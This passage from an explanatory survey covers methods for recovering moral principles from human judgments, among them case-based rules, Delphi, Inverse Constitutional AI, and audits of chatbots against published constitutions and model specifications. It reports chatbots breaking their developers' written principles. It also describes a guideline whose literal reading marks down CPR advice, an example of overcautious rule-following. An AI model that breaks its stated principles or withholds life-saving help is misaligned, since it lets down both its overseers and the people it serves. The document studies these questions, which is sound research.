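5. It does at most 1 point worse on each of four duties: staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

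Under statement 4, the car may slow down an ordinary speeding driver but not the one on the way to hospital, because slowing that driver loses 2 points on harm.

The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to identify what distinguishes them, which may be a missing duty or a difference of degree. Most of the methods described so far would treat such a pair as noise.

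The six cases still leave gaps in the rule. Suppose taking control would keep the car in its lane but cause a collision. Statement 1 makes taking control preferable, and statement 2 makes leaving the driver alone preferable, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Adding a case that covers this situation would fix the contradiction, but someone has to think of the case first.

Anderson and Anderson tested the program with 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 of them (88%) matched the program's. That figure overstates how well the rules generalise, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists worked on the project. Of the other four ethicists' 112 answers, 95 (85%) matched. On every question, a majority of the five gave the same answer as the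 program. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so they intend the method only for areas of consensus.

### Delphi: judgements without principles

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. Its developers trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, most of them from crowd workers, and deliberately taught it no general principles. Given a description of an action, Delphi labelled the action good, bad or discretionary and added a short comment.

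Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out which principles Delphi had learned. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use with people, and reworded most statements several times because Delphi was sensitive to phrasing.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Whether morality rests on personal rights, on the community or on religion and purity | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
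| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | The importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Whether everyone's welfare counts equally, and whether harming some people to help more is acceptable | Full agreement on equal welfare, none on harming some to help more |

Fraser and colleagues predicted a profile like that of young, educated, liberal Americans, and the results matched. They based the prediction on the crowd workers who supplied the judgements, most of whom seem to have come from that group.

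The profile predicted Delphi's verdicts on short stories less reliably. Delphi rejected sacrificing one person to save others in eight dilemmas, as well as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar. But it approved pulling a switch that would send the streetcar into one worker instead of five. People whose morality centres on autonomy seldom condemn a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi did. It also labelled 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which suggests it had not learned to separate moral judgements from matters of taste.

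A questionnaire can detect only the principles its designers thought to ask about. If crowd workers had also favoured people who write politely, none of these three would have revealed it.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a constitution and a language model uses it to judge chatbot answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start with people's comparisons and use a five-step method to look for the list of at most n principles that best enables a language model to reproduce the choices.

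1. *Propose.* A language model sees two answers and the person's choice, and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
2. *Cluster.* The program converts each principle into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups principles that say nearly the same thing.
3. *Sample.* It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. *Vote.* For every pair of answers, a language model states which answer each principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
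5. *Filter.* The program drops principles that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

To test the resulting constitution, the researchers give it to a language model along with pairs of answers, but not the human choices. The model predicts each choice from the principles, and the share it gets right is the reconstruction accuracy. Removing the voting and filtering steps lowered accuracy more than removing any other part of the method.

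Reconstruction accuracy depends on the model that makes the predictions as well as on the constitution, because the model has preferences of its own. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons judged by four people each, GPT-4o agreed with most human choices even without a constitution, so the principles could add little. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 66% on new pairs when given principles learned from 65 reversed pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than guessing, because it failed to follow principles that went against its own preferences.

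The method can expose preferences that nobody would put in writing. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out some that looked like biases and tested them on larger data sets, including Chatbot Arena, which contains comparisons by visitors to a public website, and PRISM, which contains conversations about values and controversial topics with people from many backgrounds.

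| "Select the response that…" | Chatbot Arena, applies to | Chatbot Arena, choice agrees | PRISM, applies to | PRISM, choice agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97% | 57% | 97% | 58% |
| provides a numbered list format | 46% | 62% | 18% | 72% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 10% | 41% | 46% | 58% |

A figure below 50% means that people tended to choose against the principle. Chatbot Arena's users disliked answers that prioritised neutrality, while PRISM's participants, who discussed more controversial subjects, mildly favoured them. Both groups leaned towards long-winded answers, which would matter to a developer who has written conciseness into a constitution.

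These figures don't show why people chose as they did. Long answers often contain more information, so raters may have wanted the information and put up with the length. The hiring manager's records had the same ambiguity when the more experienced applicant was always the older one. Findeis and colleagues accept that their method finds correlations and that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

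### More general principles

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, noticed that many proposed principles fitted only the conversation they came from. One, about a hot sauce, was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq". Later steps can discard such a principle but can't improve it, and the random choice in step 3 may keep it and drop a better one.

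The "general" version asks the language model for broader principles and picks the most central one in each cluster. The "grouped" version also shows the model three pairs of answers at a time when it proposes principles. The program measures how the chosen and rejected answers in each pair differ in content, style and sentiment, and groups pairs with similar differences in the hope that one principle explains all three.

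| Test data | Original method | General version | Grouped version | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to follow five known principles | 92% | 94% | 93% | 62.5% |
| Pairs whose ratings differ by at least 2 points out of 5 | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% | 56.6% |

The last column gives the accuracy with principles that have nothing to do with the data, such as preferring cats to dogs. The grouped version gained five points on pairs with a clear difference in quality. On the harmlessness comparisons, which are closest to what developers collect, neither version changed the accuracy, and all three methods beat the irrelevant principles by only about four points. Henneking and Beger attribute this to the subtle differences between the answers in that data set, which even people struggle to explain.

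Giving the model each answer's rating raised the general version's accuracy on the middle data set from 73.8% to 76.8%. Principles would therefore be easier to recover from a survey that records how much better one answer is than another.

### Why a list of principles doesn't settle a choice

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines these votes into a choice. In the original method, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and picks an answer, so nobody can see how it weighs one principle against another.

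In the daughter's question, answer A is to tell her father that he is dying and answer B is to let him keep hoping. Suppose the constitution says to prefer answers that are honest, comforting and respectful of family customs. The annotator decides that honesty favours A and the other two principles favour B.

An executor that counts votes picks B by two to one. Another executor might follow whichever relevant principle has the best record on past choices. If honesty matched 70% of them and the others 60%, it would pick A. A language model could pick either, and might rely on an unlisted consideration. A different annotator might decide that the truth would comfort the father more in the end, which would change the vote count. Each of these procedures follows the constitution, because it doesn't rank its principles or define "comforting".

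Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters on three data sets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) with six model set-ups: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of data set and set-up, they built a constitution of 30 principles, adding at each step the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. They then applied each constitution to new pairs in five ways.

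A refined method, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones after looking at cases where they fail. The original method produced principles such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags". ICAI+ produced broader principles, often with exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user asks for brevity.

| How the principles are combined | Choices reconstructed, original | Choices reconstructed, refined | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
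|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

At best, the principles reconstructed about 65% of choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the errors are unavoidable because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another.

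With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on 73% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, two methods this accurate would agree on about 53%, so sharing a constitution brings them closer. But on the other 27%, the choice depended on which method applied the principles. The language model was also about four percentage points more accurate than the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues think it filled gaps in the principles with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy doesn't come from the constitution. Refining the principles nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy, so a developer can use a majority vote, which anyone can check, and lose little accuracy.

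Decision trees did worse partly because they need many branches to count. Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is 16,384, whereas a tree that follows a fixed order of priority needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to rely on only a few principles, even if raters weigh many.

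### When models read the same principle differently

Clifford and colleagues also had all six models vote on the same 60 original and 60 refined principles. With the original principles, two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair of answers. When both thought it applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. Refined principles raised this only to 73%. For comparison, a single model that judged the original principles twice gave the same vote 80.5% of the time.

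Much of the disagreement is random, since a model contradicts itself on about a fifth of votes. The rest reflects differences in how models interpret the words. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, accounts for some of the disagreement. The other five agreed on about 75% of votes on the original principles.

The principles also depend on which model discovers them. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of choices, respectively, but had little in common. DeepSeek's list favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite the user to say more, and it included a principle about cash-flow advice. An auditor comparing one of these lists with a company's code might find a conflict that is absent from the other list.

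### Checking a data set against a stated constitution

A developer who already has a constitution can avoid this last problem by skipping the discovery step and testing the constitution's principles. For each pair of answers, an annotator decides whether a principle applies and, if so, which answer it favours. The developer then counts how often the principle applies and how often the human choice agrees with it.

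Suppose the principle "refer people with health worries to a doctor" applies to 200 of 1,000 pairs, and the human choice agrees with it on 150 of those. Its coverage is 20% and its accuracy is 75%. If the raters' choices had nothing to do with the principle or anything connected with it, about 100 would have agreed with it. The 50 disagreements have several possible explanations, which call for different responses.

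| What a disagreement could mean | How to check |
|---|---|
| Another stated principle outweighed this one | See whether any other principle favours the chosen answer |
| The annotator misread the principle or the answers | Ask a second annotator, preferably a person |
| The rater slipped | Show the rater the same pair again |
| Raters hold a preference that conflicts with the principle | Look for a pattern in the 50 pairs, or extract principles from them |
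| The principle is badly worded or lacks an exception | Read the cases and ask whether the raters were right |

Annotator errors alone could account for many of the 50. Clifford and colleagues' models repeated their own votes 80.5% of the time. If each vote has the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance is about 11%, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. At that rate, the check would produce about 22 disagreements even if raters had followed the principle every time.

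A principle can also be badly worded. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) examined a statement in OpenAI's published guidelines about preventing imminent harm, which requires the chatbot to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When chatbots explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them down for violating this statement, even though CPR would prevent the harm.

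The 150 agreements also need careful interpretation, because raters may have chosen the more detailed answer each time, and detailed answers may be more likely to mention a doctor. To separate a preference for detail from a preference for mentioning a doctor, the developer could look at pairs in which the shorter answer mentions a doctor and the longer one doesn't.

Another approach is to ask people about the principles themselves. In *Beyond Preferences: Learning Alignment Principles Grounded in Human Reasons and Values*, a 2026 paper on generating constitutions, 51 people compared two complete constitutions and another 50 judged individual principles. Both groups considered what they personally wanted and what would suit the US population. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. It suggests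 testing whether people respond the same way to equivalent wordings, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Someone who accepts one and rejects the other may not have a settled view to include in a constitution.

### Human choices against 21 public principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on two real data sets, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took their 21 stated principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up a constitution with public input. The principles include rejecting cruelty, respecting human rights and being helpful. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured.

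The principles are in consensus when at least one favours one answer and none favours the other. They conflict when they favour different answers, which happened in 15–20% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either answer. Buyl and colleagues counted how often a choice went against a consensus.

| Who or what chose | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data |
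|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on these choices | 22–23% | 13–14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's figures are meaningless here because they compare its choices with its own reading of the principles. The human figures also depend on GPT-4o's reading, and a "consensus" can rest on one principle while the other 20 favour neither answer. Buyl and colleagues call choices against a consensus arbitrary, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the raters hadn't seen the 21 principles and some may have had a good reason that the list leaves out. The figures do show that reward models trained on such data will often favour answers that the public principles count against.

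When principles conflicted, the researchers recorded which ones the rater sided with and gave each principle a score, much as the Bradley–Terry model scores answers. In the Anthropic data, raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense in data collected to reduce harm.

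The Kendall distance is the share of pairs of principles that a model ranks in the opposite order from the raters. It was 14% and 21% for the two reward models. For the chatbots trained with them, it rose from 69% to 71% for Llama and from 39% to 44% for Mistral. The reward models had largely learned the raters' priorities, but there is no sign that the chatbots picked them up. The researchers measured the chatbots' priorities by asking them which of two answers was better, so the chatbots might follow the raters' priorities more closely in their own writing. Llama also went against the consensus in about two-thirds of the Anthropic pairs, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it had trouble with the question format.

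### Chatbots against their developers' own documents

The most extensive test of a published specification, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), used requests that forced a choice between two good values. Language models wrote the requests from 150,000 random pairs drawn from a list of 3,307 values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve chatbots from four companies answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the chatbots disagreed. They disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of 300,000 varied requests.

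The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the 12 chatbots disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
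| Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that joint failures are evidence of a fault in the document. If five models give very different answers and none complies, complying may be impossible. The researchers read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other. In the cloud request, for example, a principle about following the user's instructions conflicts with one about honesty. Some joint failures may have a simpler cause, such as a request that leads every model to make the same mistake.

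The judges agreed on only about 70% of verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. The results therefore depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. For the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority verdict, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Much of the judges' disagreement came from different readings of the Model Spec, as when Clifford and colleagues' models interpreted the same principle differently.

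Ahmed and colleagues used each developer's own model to judge whether its chatbot followed the developer's rules, which makes the results harder for the developer to dispute. They wrote 2,360 prompts for 118 statements from three companies' documents. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The companies' scores are also hard to compare, because the documents set different requirements and Google's was a list of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

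Newer models violate their developers' written principles less often. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) used an automated auditor to put models under pressure over several turns, searched separately for failures in single answers, and checked each suspected violation against the developer's document. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI now publishes its own tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

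A lower violation rate is an improvement only where the document is right. If a chatbot followed the statement on imminent harm to the letter, the judges would score it higher, but it would stop explaining how to perform CPR.
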